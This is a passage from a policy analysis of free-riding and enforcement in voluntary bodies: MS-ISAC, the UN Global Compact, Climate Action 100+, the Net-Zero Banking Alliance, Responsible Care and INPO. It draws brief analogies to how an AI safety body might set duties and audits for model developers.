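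It is harder to judge whether governments could afford the fee. In September 2025 about two thirds of states told CIS that membership was too expensive. The highest statewide fee in the table is $850,000, a small sum for a state of 15 million people, so "too expensive" may have meant that other spending mattered more. The smallest local governments have a better case for saying they can't afford to join. A fee of $1,495 is 0.5% of the budget of a village that spends $300,000 a year, but only 0.006% of a $25 million budget.

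CIS offered these small bodies free or discounted membership, but few of its members received it. In June, 254 of its 1,592 members with budgets under $25 million got it. More would probably have asked for a free year if a lack of money had been the only obstacle. A village with no computer staff may never have heard of the offer, and one that had could see that it might have to pay in the second year.

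Federal rules made paying harder still. From August 2025, local governments could not spend federal cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC membership. A North Dakota official told StateScoop that he had hoped to use such a grant to cover his whole state. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) reports that in June 2026 FEMA, which runs the grants, allowed recipients to buy single services from the Center for Internet Security (CIS) but still not membership, because it could not tell whether the price of a bundle was reasonable. CIS has since announced that grants can pay for membership too (*Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*). If many former members now return, cost probably kept them away.

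Many of the lost members may never have been active. In June thousands of local governments had neither cancelled nor paid, and CIS had only recently begun to remove them, starting with those that used few of its services. Those that did use the services had done so for more than eight months without paying. This is the closest thing to free-riding in the case, though CIS had chosen to let them stay. The long grace period also gave other members a reason to put off paying.

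Local bodies could stay for free in states that bought statewide membership, so comparing those states with the rest gives a rough test of how much the fee mattered. According to CIS, these states hold 38% of the country's population. If members were spread in proportion to population, these states had about 7,000 of the 18,574 free members. Texas fits this assumption fairly well, with about 9% of the population and 8% of the members. By June only 2,895 local bodies had enrolled under statewide purchases, or about 41% of the estimated 7,000. In the rest of the country, about 2,700 of an estimated 11,500 members remained, or 23%.

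| | Estimated free members | Members in June 2026 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with statewide membership | 7,000 | 2,895 | 41% |
| All other states | 11,500 | about 2,700 | 23% |

The gap between 41% and 23% suggests that the fee drove some members away. But more than half of the old members seem to have dropped out even where local bodies had nothing to pay, which suggests inactive members, slow paperwork or lost interest. These estimates are crude, because some states had bought membership only a few months earlier and some of their local bodies may have bought their own memberships first. States that were willing to pay may also have already had more committed local governments.

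There is no proper comparison group of similar governments that kept the free service, because the federal government withdrew its money from the whole country at once. Some members may also have left because the service got worse, since the March 2025 cut had already reduced outreach and some threat analysis. Dues-funded centres in other industries aren't a proper comparison group either. Health-ISAC, which serves health organisations, charges by revenue and gives every tier the same benefits, but its members didn't have a free service that suddenly ended.

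CIS could get closer to an answer by using its own records to compare school districts just below and just above a budget of $25 million, where the fee goes up and the hardship offer ends. A district that spends $24 million is otherwise much like one that spends $26 million, so if far fewer of the slightly larger districts joined, price would be the likely reason. The comparison would not show whether the districts that stayed out were free-riding or short of money.

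### Whether the remaining data suffice

John Gilligan, the head of CIS, conceded in September 2025 that the quality of the MS-ISAC's information might drop slightly. In June 2026 he said it was as good as before and that CIS had increased its analysis. Cybersecurity Dive reported that all three automatic sources of data had shrunk only slightly. The members that left had presumably supplied much less data than those that stayed.

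Colin Ahern, New York's director of security and intelligence, answers that the federal withdrawal will "shrink visibility" and reduce information sharing. Senator Mark Warner, who has proposed a bill to restore the funding, similarly complains about "information silos".

An example with invented figures shows how both sides could be right. Suppose the MS-ISAC learns of an attack only when it hits a member, and its share of all local governments falls from 20% to 6%, a loss of 70%. If an attacker uses the same method on 20 governments chosen at random, the chance that at least one is a member falls from 99% to 71%. If the attacker chooses only five, the chance falls from 67% to 27%. The MS-ISAC would still notice most large campaigns but miss many small ones, and its staff might not realise how many they were missing.

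Gilligan's assurance may also have come too early. Under the rules CIS published in 2025, members that had federally funded security programs on their devices could keep them at no extra cost until 30 September 2026, with no guarantee after that. If many members then dropped the programs, the MS-ISAC would lose part of its largest stream of data. Thousands of local governments also no longer receive the alerts in time, so even excellent data would not protect them.

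### What a state's bulk purchase changes

When a state buys membership for all its local governments, a town can't save money by leaving. In the ten-firm example, one buyer paying for all ten firms would gain 3 for every unit it paid, instead of 0.3, so it would choose the full tier. A state that cares about all its towns is in a similar position.

Statewide membership can also cost less. CIS says it costs $400 to $900 per covered body in a state of 15 to 25 million people, compared with at least $1,495 for a body that joins alone without a discount. But the saving depends on how many enrol. A state of that size with 1,500 eligible bodies pays $567 per member if all of them enrol, but $2,267 if only a quarter do.

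Getting local bodies to enrol is therefore still a problem. Texas bought membership for more than 6,000 eligible bodies, according to Government Technology's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*, but only about 1,500 had belonged when membership was free to everyone. Some local governments may not want their state to see their security problems. The *Membership Agreement* (2026) for bodies whose state pays allows MS-ISAC to give the state data that identify the local body. States may want such data, and the North Dakota official had wished he could see how his local governments did in their security reviews.

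The prospect of a bulk purchase can also delay payment. Many local governments told CIS that they were waiting to see what their state would do. CIS responded by offering to refund members for the months that a state's later purchase covers. If a town pays $1,495 and its state buys membership six months later, the town can get back half, or about $750.

States can still pay less by covering only their own agencies, as eight did in February. Such a state continues to receive warnings based on data from other states' towns, but it supplies less data itself unless its own towns pay to join. Virginia, for example, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had to "scale down" its agreement after the federal funding ended.

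A bulk purchase also makes many members depend on one budget. Local bodies in a statewide membership stay in good standing only if their state has paid. Tennessee initially sponsored its local governments for one year, and Connecticut doesn't know whether it can continue sponsoring its own. The federal agreement was a bulk purchase for the whole country, and when it ended, more than 18,000 organisations lost their free membership on the same day.

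## Corporate alliances with light and heavy options: the UN Global Compact and Climate Action 100+

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000. Companies that join promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report on their progress each year. Like the MS-ISAC, the Compact was free to join at first and later began to charge, but it gave larger companies a choice of two prices. Climate Action 100+, an alliance of investors that presses large companies to cut greenhouse gas emissions, asked its members for a stronger promise instead of more money, and several of its largest members then left.

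### The Compact before compulsory fees

By 2016 more than 8,900 companies had joined the Compact, but only 20% gave it money, according to a UN Global Compact strategy document (2016). The median payment among those that did was $500.

Large companies were more likely to pay than small ones, but most still gave nothing. Of the companies with annual revenue above $5 billion, 31% paid, compared with 15% of those below $50 million. The large companies that gave nothing could have afforded to contribute. Many of them fit the definition of free riders, since they used the Compact's name and guidance while other companies and governments paid for its staff. But payment was voluntary, so they broke no promise by not paying. A company could also do more for the ten principles by improving its factories than by donating to the Compact.

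### Signatories and Participants

The Compact first planned to make fees compulsory in January 2017, but it adjusted the plan after its national branches, called Local Networks, objected to how the income would be shared. UN Global Compact's *UNGC Board Meeting Report* (2017) gives January 2018 as the new starting date. From then on, a company with revenue above $50 million had to join either as a Signatory or, at twice the price, as a Participant. Smaller companies could remain Signatories without paying the central office.

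The table compares the two prices in a 2018 UN Global Compact guide with the single fee that later replaced them, as listed on the Compact's *Our Finances* page.

| Annual revenue | Signatory, 2018 | Participant, 2018 | Later single fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $30 billion | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| $10–30 billion | $10,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| $5–10 billion | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
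| $1–5 billion | $7,500 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $500 million–1 billion | $5,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| $250–500 million | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $50–250 million | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| $25–50 million | local fee, if any | $2,500 | local fee |
| Under $25 million | local fee, if any | $1,250 | local fee |

Participants got guided training, tailored advice, invitations to global events and a fuller profile on the Compact's website. They could also join Action Platforms (working groups on particular subjects) for a further fee. Signatories got the helpdesk, the library, a basic profile, access to the Local Network in their home country and a logo.

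Signatories promised to follow the same ten principles as Participants and had to file the same yearly report, so choosing the cheaper Signatory tier saved money without reducing a company's obligations. Signatories also kept the benefit that many companies probably valued most, an official link with the United Nations. In the ten-firm example, a basic tier like this has a high *a*, and most firms should choose it.

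The Compact expected most companies to choose the cheaper Signatory tier. In its 2016 strategy, it aimed for more than 5,000 Signatories and between 500 and 2,500 Participants. Even among companies with revenue above $5 billion, it forecast that 56% would become Signatories and 35% would choose a more expensive option. It expected to remove the remaining 9% for not paying.

It is unclear how many companies chose each tier, because the Foundation for the Global Compact, the separate body that collects the fees, combines both tiers in one line of its published accounts and doesn't count the companies in each. Its fee revenue rose from $9.6 million in 2019 to $13.9 million in 2020 (*Audited Financial Statements December 31, 2020*), then fell to $13.6 million in 2021 (*Audited Financial Statements December 31, 2021*). The 2016 strategy had projected $21 million to $22 million for the New York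 office in 2021. Starting a year late explains part of the shortfall, and the Compact also changed how it shared money with the Local Networks.

The 2020 jump in fees is less impressive than it looks, because the foundation counts a fee as revenue when a company commits to pay. The money owed to the foundation rose by $4.7 million that year, more than the $4.3 million increase in fees. Some of that debt may have been donor pledges, but companies seem to have paid much of the fee increase only in 2021, when the amount owed fell by $2.3 million. A company in either tier can temporarily lower the cost of its membership by accepting an invoice and paying it late.

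### Why the Compact dropped the choice

In January 2022 the Compact announced that it would replace the two tiers with one. In the *2022 Annual Letter to UN Global Compact Participants from Sanda Ojiambo*, the Compact's chief executive described the new model as simpler and said it would give every company access to all programmes, including the training (Ojiambo, 2022). She said companies with revenue above $10 billion would pay more, and the new fees would help fund stronger Local Networks, better programmes and more support for small businesses. Existing members would pay the new fees from 2023. New applicants already saw them in a June 2022 guide (UN Global Compact, 2022).

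Ojiambo did not mention free-riding, but the new price list removed the discount mainly for the companies that could most easily do without it. For companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue, the single fee equals the old Participant fee, so former Signatories paid twice as much. For Signatories above $30 billion, the fee tripled. Between $50 million and $500 million, the single fee equals the old Signatory fee, so former Participants paid half as much and former Signatories got the extra services at no extra charge.

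Ojiambo also wrote in the letter that a majority of members would see no significant change in what they paid, which gives a clue to the missing counts. Among members with revenue above $50 million, the price stayed the same only for Signatories below $500 million and Participants between $1 billion and $10 billion. The larger Signatories, whose fees rose by at least half, were therefore probably a minority. This is weak evidence about the choices of the largest companies, because small firms made up much of the membership.

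The Compact forecast that, of 100 companies with revenue above $5 billion, 56 would become Signatories at $10,000 and 35 would pay at least the Participant fee of $20,000. Together they would bring in $1.26 million, excluding fees for special projects. A single price of $20,000 would raise the same amount from 63 companies, so the Compact could end the choice of tiers and lose up to 28 of the 91 members it expected to keep without losing revenue.

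Income held up after the change. Grantable's *Foundation for the Global Compact*, a summary of tax filings, lists the foundation's total revenue as $41.5 million in 2022, $49.2 million in 2023 and $48.3 million in 2024, up from $24.6 million in the 2021 accounts. These totals include grants and other income as well as fees. The largest rise came before existing members had to pay the new prices, so ending the cheap tier can't be its main cause.

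### Removing companies that stop reporting

The Compact can remove a company that fails to file its yearly report. Under the original rules, described by CSRwire, a company went through two warning stages and lost its membership only after missing two deadlines and spending another year listed as "inactive". The Compact first removed companies this way in January 2008, when it expelled 394. By February 2012 the total had reached 3,123, according to TriplePundit's *UN Global Compact Expels Thousands of Companies* (2012).

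| Period | Companies removed | As a share of members due to report |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2013 | 99 | 3% |
| Second half of 2013 | 107 | 2% |
| First half of 2014 | 285 | not reported |
| Second half of 2014 | 372 | 10% |

These figures come from press releases by UN Global Compact (2013), UN Global Compact (2014) and UN Global Compact (2015). They understate the problem, because far more companies missed their deadlines than lost their membership. In 2013, 7,704 members were due to report and 4,838 did. Nearly 2,900 didn't, and the Compact expelled 206 companies that year. Some of the others would have reported late. The rest could keep calling themselves members until the Compact completed its slow expulsion procedure.

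The Compact now removes members faster. A company that misses the 31 July deadline has until 31 December to file, and otherwise loses its membership the next day, according to UN Global Compact's *Non-business application handbook*. UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* page gives a cumulative total of 16,095, including universities and other non-businesses, which is more than the roughly 12,900 companies and other organisations that belonged to the Compact in 2016. The Compact still grew in the 2010s because new members outnumbered expelled ones, so the total number of members would have shown almost none of this turnover.

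Not every company that stopped reporting was a free rider. The 2016 strategy lists small companies dropping out as a threat to the Compact. A small company may have had nobody to write the report, while a large company with a sustainability department has no such excuse. Distinguishing free riders from companies that lacked the staff to report would require comparing how often companies of different sizes lost their membership, ideally before and after 2018.

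The Compact also delists companies more reliably for failing to report than for bad conduct. Companies write their own reports, and a company that treats its workers badly can stay in the Compact as long as it files one. In 2017 the board recommended an automated review of all reports, with staff checking those of high-risk companies by hand. It also recommended ending automatic acceptance of new members, scrutinizing high-risk applicants more closely, and excluding tobacco companies and makers of certain weapons. Such entry rules address adverse selection, which expelling companies for late reports can hardly do.

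The political scientists Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash compared Compact members with non-members among nearly 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010. Their 2015 article was about "bluewashing", which means using an association with the UN, whose flag is blue, to improve a company's image. Members did better than non-members on superficial measures but worse on those that are costly to improve, as one would expect if companies joined for the reputation and made only the cheap improvements. This doesn't prove that joining made them worse, since companies with a poor record may have had more reason to join. The data also end long before the Compact introduced its tiers, so the study can't show whether Participants behaved better than Signatories.

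### Climate Action 100+ asks for more

Climate Action 100+ began in December 2017 and grew to about 700 investors, who use their influence as shareholders to press for change at the companies that emit the most greenhouse gases. In the first phase, they asked these companies to put their boards in charge of climate risk, cut emissions and disclose more. In June 2023 the alliance announced a second phase, running until 2030, in which members would press companies to carry out their plans for cutting emissions as well as publish them.

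On 15 February 2024 JPMorgan Asset Management and State Street Global Advisors said they were leaving Climate Action 100+. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, said the same day that it would transfer its membership to BlackRock International, a smaller arm outside the United States. The bond manager Pimco left at about the same time, and Invesco followed within weeks. According to press reports, JPMorgan, State Street and BlackRock withdrew nearly $14 trillion in assets from the alliance, though they were only three of its 700 members.

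The companies gave different reasons. JPMorgan said it had built its own team and methods for talking to companies about climate risk, so it no longer needed the alliance. State Street said the second phase conflicted with its independent approach to voting its shares. BlackRock said that from June 2024 members would have to commit to using client assets to pursue emissions cuts, whatever those clients had asked for, and that this raised legal problems, particularly in the United States.

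All three were also under political pressure. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, led by Jim Jordan, were investigating whether investors in climate alliances had broken antitrust law by colluding. The committee had subpoenaed BlackRock and State Street in December 2023, two months before they announced their decisions. Several Republican-led states had withdrawn public money from BlackRock or threatened to stop doing business with asset managers they accused of boycotting oil and gas.

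The simplest explanation for the departures is that the new duty and the political pressure worked together, since neither explains them well alone. Republican officials had been attacking these firms since at least 2022, but the firms stayed in the alliance until the second phase approached. European investors faced the same new duty, and most of them stayed. A written commitment to use clients' money to reduce emissions would have given an antitrust investigator or a hostile state treasurer something to quote, so the duty was much more dangerous for an American firm than for a Dutch pension fund.

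JPMorgan's reason, that it had built its own team of climate specialists, is the least convincing as an explanation of timing, because it doesn't explain why the firm left on the same day that two competitors decided to pull back. JPMorgan may still have needed the alliance less than before, and if its own team pressed companies just as hard, it wouldn't be free-riding. But an asset manager that left and did nothing would still benefit if other investors persuaded an oil company to prepare for tighter climate rules, because it would still own the shares. Climate Action 100+ can't withhold that benefit.

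### BlackRock's smaller membership

By transferring its membership to its international arm, BlackRock reduced its commitment to an alliance that had no lighter tier. Its name stayed on the member list, but the new commitment covered only the assets of clients that had chosen to pursue emissions cuts through that arm. Updegrove similarly advises large corporations to join a consortium through a subsidiary.

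Legal and commercial pressure explain BlackRock's transfer better than free-riding does. BlackRock reduced its membership where the legal risk was greatest and kept it where European clients wanted it. A firm that had lost interest in the alliance would have had no reason to keep any membership. A firm trying to save staff time would have gained little, since the alliance's work on each company takes about as long whether the investor represents $10 trillion or a fraction of it.

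However, BlackRock had already become a less active ally. It voted for 47% of shareholder proposals on environmental and social matters in the year to June 2021 but only about 7% two years later. BlackRock said the later proposals were more prescriptive and often poorly argued, and votes on all such proposals are only a rough measure of what a firm did for one climate alliance. But the votes suggest that the alliance did not have the full voting power of BlackRock's assets behind it even before February 2024, so it probably lost less influence than the $14 trillion figure implies.

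### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which 43 banks founded in April 2021 with United Nations support, tried to keep its members by loosening its requirements. Members had originally promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set targets consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan left between December 2024 and early January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

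In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the rules so that a bank could aim for warming "well below" 2°C instead. The American banks didn't return. HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS followed in August. Barclays said that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. In October the remaining banks voted to end the alliance as a membership body and keep only its guidance.

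Relaxing a target helps members that find it too costly, but it does little for a bank that doesn't want to be seen in a climate alliance at all. Being seen in one was probably the American banks' main concern. Weaker rules can also put off the most committed members. The German ethical bank GLS had already left in 2023 because other members kept financing new fossil fuel projects.

The later departures look more like the chain in the ten-firm example. Barclays said in effect that the alliance was worth less to it without the banks that had left. It didn't complain about the cost of the targets, which by August were easier to meet than when it joined. The American banks' exit may therefore have hurt the alliance most by making membership less useful, and perhaps more conspicuous, for the Europeans. Political pressure may also have influenced Barclays and HSBC, since both do business in the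 United States.

### Depth against numbers

Suppose every member of an alliance contributes one unit of effort and the alliance raises the duty to *d* units. If the members are equal and those that stay comply, total effort rises only if more than 1/*d* of them stay. Doubling the duty therefore raises total effort if more than half the members stay, and tripling it does so if more than a third stay. This means a heavy duty that drives out half the members can achieve more than a light one that keeps them all.

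The result changes if some members were already contributing nothing, because their departure does not reduce total effort. Suppose 40 of an alliance's 100 members contribute one unit each and the other 60 contribute nothing. If the alliance doubles the required contribution and loses all 60 nominal members and ten of the contributors, total effort still rises from 40 to 60 units. Most of the companies in the Compact contributed no money in 2016, so compulsory fees could hardly have reduced its fee income. The Compact accepted this reasoning when it set a goal of keeping at least 60% of the companies that would have to pay.

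Counting effort this way leaves out how members benefit from each other's membership. An oil company may take an alliance less seriously once the largest shareholders have left, however hard the remaining ones work. The banks' alliance stopped being useful to Barclays for a similar reason. This effect matters more for an alliance that depends on a few very large members than for the Compact, which has thousands of companies.

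The kind of duty also affects who leaves. The Compact raised its fees for large companies, which could decide whether the UN connection was worth another $10,000. Climate Action 100+ asked members for a promise about their conduct, which exposed some to lawsuits and political attack but put little burden on others. A safety body that required developers to agree on when to delay a model could face the same uneven response, because competitors that jointly restrict what they sell invite antitrust questions. Lower dues wouldn't compensate a developer for that risk.

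A developer that wanted to remain a member on lighter terms could copy BlackRock by signing through a subsidiary that sells its models in one region, while the parent company that trains them signed nothing. A safety body could prevent this by requiring the company that controls the model's training and release to sign, much as the Agentic AI Foundation counts the ultimate parent's staff when it sets dues. The developer would then have to accept the full duty or leave, and the body would have to be prepared to lose it.

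## Self-regulation with and without sanctions: Responsible Care and INPO

The American chemical and nuclear industries each responded to a disaster by setting up a programme to police their own members. Neither programme had a less demanding tier. Every company in the chemical industry's main trade association had to accept the whole of its code, Responsible Care, and every utility that ran a nuclear reactor joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). But for more than a decade, a chemical company could meet its duties largely on paper, so it could remain a member while doing little. That was much harder at INPO, whose inspectors visited plants and watched people work.

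### A code without inspectors

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the chemical industry was already poor. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the first large study of Responsible Care, reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. King and Lenox compare this shared reputation to a common resource such as a fishery, which any user can damage at the others' expense.

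According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, who studied the Canadian programme, Responsible Care began in the mid-1980s and had versions in 45 countries by 2000. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in the United States in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. In the late 1990s the association had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output.

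Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects from emergency planning to the supervision of distributors. The codes specified what a company should organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing" reductions in waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

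The association's policy was to remove any company that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled anyone. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it limits how far competitors can jointly punish another company. Money was another reason. Nash notes in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) that trade associations depend on their members' dues and that a company under pressure can quit. It would still benefit from much of the association's lobbying after leaving.

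The association gradually put more pressure on its members. At first only a hired consultant knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 for carrying out the whole code and began giving the names of slow companies to one of its committees, whose members urged those companies to do more. In June 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and show them the ranking. According to Nash, some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, so companies that did nothing risked slightly more than the lack of expulsions suggests.

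### What happened to emissions

King and Lenox tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. American factories above a certain size must report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The study used these reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

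A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by the size of spill that requires emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and branch of the industry. They counted a plant as dirty for its type if it emitted more than predicted.

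In 1990, Responsible Care members were dirtier than other firms of their size and type, and also worked in dirtier branches of the industry. Over the next six years they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half during the period studied and improved faster after 1990 than before, but the members didn't speed up. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped mainly by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

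King and Lenox interpret these results as opportunism, with dirty companies using membership to protect their image. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The association dates from 1872 and imposed the code on companies that already belonged, so its 1990 membership is little evidence of which companies would join a lax scheme to protect their image. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

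Members may also have improved more slowly because they reported their emissions more carefully than others or had plants that were harder to clean up. To remove such permanent differences, King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The negative effect was then no longer statistically significant. However, the number of members grew only from 130 to 160 between 1990 and 1996, so this comparison depends on few companies. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down.

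### Allowing for the choice to join

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. A simple comparison of members and non-members understates the programme's effect if companies join because their plants are hard to clean up and they want advice, and overstates it if they join because they were going to clean up anyway. The remedy is to find something that encourages a company to join but has no direct effect on the plant being studied.

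Companies join Responsible Care as a whole, so to estimate its effect on one plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked at the circumstances of the company's other plants. In their example, local rules require Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has less extra work to do to meet the code, which makes membership more attractive. But the New Jersey rules don't directly reduce pollution at Dow's plant in Louisiana. Comparing plants whose owners had stronger and weaker reasons to join because of their other plants gives a better estimate of the effect of membership itself.

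In this draft of the study, which covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher. In the version published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants, membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%, equal to about four years of the industry's usual decline. The size of the increase evidently depends on the sample and method, but none of the average results shows that membership reduced pollution.

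The method fails if cleaner techniques spread between a company's plants. If Dow's engineers took what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, for example, the New Jersey rules would have reduced pollution at both. But that spread would have made Responsible Care look more effective than it was, so it can't explain why members appeared to pollute more.

The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents. The difference may be that companies followed the parts of the code that helped them. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so the company has reason to follow advice on preventing one even if nobody checks, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.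 An AI developer similarly has its own reasons to prevent the theft of its models, but less reason to spend money preventing harm to strangers.

### Trade associations that expelled members

Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared Responsible Care with three other American trade programmes to find out whether dirtier companies were more likely to belong. They concluded that a real threat of expulsion can prevent this adverse selection.

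Nash's chapter describes how the same four programmes worked in about 2000:

| Programme | Outside checks | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Textile manufacturers' Encouraging Environmental Excellence | None yet; joining the programme was optional | Peer pressure |
| Responsible Care | Optional review by a team that included other companies' managers | Disclosure to other members |
| Forest and paper companies' Sustainable Forestry Initiative | Optional | Expulsion |
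| Chemical distributors' Responsible Distribution Process | Compulsory, by an outside auditor | Expulsion |

Comparing four programmes in different industries can't isolate the effect of expulsion, because a company that sells wood products has different reasons to join a scheme than one that makes pesticides. The distributors' programme is still a useful comparison with Responsible Care, because distributors handle many of the same chemicals.

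The distributors' association suspended several companies for missing its first deadline in 1992. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused an outside review of their written policies. When it made on-site audits compulsory in 1998, it expelled nine more for refusing them. By April 2000 the auditor had completed more than 120 inspections and found that three companies needed a second one.

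The distributors wanted these audits for commercial reasons. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check how their distributors handled their products, so a distributor might face a separate inspection by every supplier. A single recognised audit could replace many of these inspections. Manufacturers could also stop dealing with a distributor that handled chemicals badly, and a few had. A distributor that avoided the work therefore risked losing its suppliers as well as its membership.

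Some manufacturers thought even the compulsory audit was too weak, because it confirmed only that a distributor had the right procedures. They negotiated a further inspection for sites that handled especially dangerous chemicals. For example, inspectors would describe how workers actually unloaded trucks, whereas the ordinary audit might confirm only that the site had a written procedure for it.

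### Responsible Care adds outside auditors

The association announced an overhaul of Responsible Care in 2002. By then, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original code, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). A company that followed the law was therefore already doing most of what the old code required. When the Duke Chronicle reported King and Lenox's results in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's defenders replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes.

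Certification by independent auditors became a membership condition in 2005. All members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. This answered the most common criticism of the programme, that companies judged their own work. But the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and checking its goals. They did not set a limit on emissions.

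Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared how emissions changed at members' and non-members' plants when certification became compulsory. If emissions had started to fall faster only at members' plants, certification would be the likely cause. They also accounted for the choice to join, using a method like Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's. They found no statistically discernible effect on average.

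*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010, found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents either. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a small improvement. Members may also have prepared for the audits before 2005, which would make the change that year look smaller.

Andrew King was more positive about the reform. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he cites a federal report that said his work with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". His research may well have helped bring about outside audits, but later studies suggest that the audits did not change emissions. A safety body could repeat this mistake by certifying that a developer has a procedure for testing models without checking whether the tests work or whether anyone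 acts on the results.

### How INPO inspects and ranks its members

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities that operated American reactors founded INPO before the end of the year, and all of them joined. The title of Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

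INPO's main work is evaluating plants. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees on loan from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each site. The loaned employees know what a well-run plant looks like, and they take ideas back to their own plants. The team reads procedures and watches control room operators, maintenance crews and training sessions. It then presents its criticisms to the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive. The utility responds with a plan to fix each problem, and the next team checks whether it has done so.

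INPO also rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5. In the system Rees describes, INPO's president showed these ratings to the chief executives of all the utilities at a private annual meeting, so an executive whose plant had done badly had to sit there while his peers saw its score. Many of these chief executives had little experience of reactors and might not have understood a technical report, but they all understood what it meant to rank last. They also controlled the budget and could replace the plant's managers.

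If a company still did too little, INPO's president could visit its chief executive or write to its board. Other chief executives could also press the company, and they had a better reason to interfere than members of an ordinary trade association because their own businesses depended on its conduct.

The utilities also had money at stake. They own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. A badly run plant may therefore cost its owner more to insure, and a utility that left INPO would have to find cover elsewhere. Under the 1988 amendments to the federal Price-Anderson Act, each operator could also owe up to $63 million per reactor if an accident at any plant led to claims beyond that plant's ordinary insurance.

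The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency with its own inspectors at every plant, could fine an operator or shut down its reactor, but INPO could not. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, call the NRC INPO's "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case closed it.

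### Peach Bottom

Peer pressure failed for years at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO repeatedly criticised the plant during the 1980s, but the company's executives did not fix its problems. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

The company then drew up a recovery plan, which INPO considered inadequate. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's directors that the problem was its senior management, not just the operators. Soon afterwards the company's president resigned and its chairman retired. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989.

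INPO seems to have supplied detailed knowledge and a credible professional judgement, while most of the pressure on the company came from the NRC. INPO's evaluators had noticed the plant's problems, but the executives could ignore them as long as the reactor kept running. After the shutdown, ignoring them became very expensive, because the company had to buy replacement electricity and needed the NRC's permission to restart. INPO then wrote to the directors and told them whom to hold responsible, which a regulator might have been more reluctant to do.

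### Why utilities could not join cheaply

INPO had a few dozen member companies, so all their chief executives could meet in one room. Responsible Care had more than 100 members in an industry of about 1,500 firms. According to Olson's theory, small groups can notice and discourage free-riding more easily. A small group helps, but larger groups can also enforce strict membership conditions. The distributors' association evidently had well over a hundred members, and it still ended the membership of companies that refused inspection.

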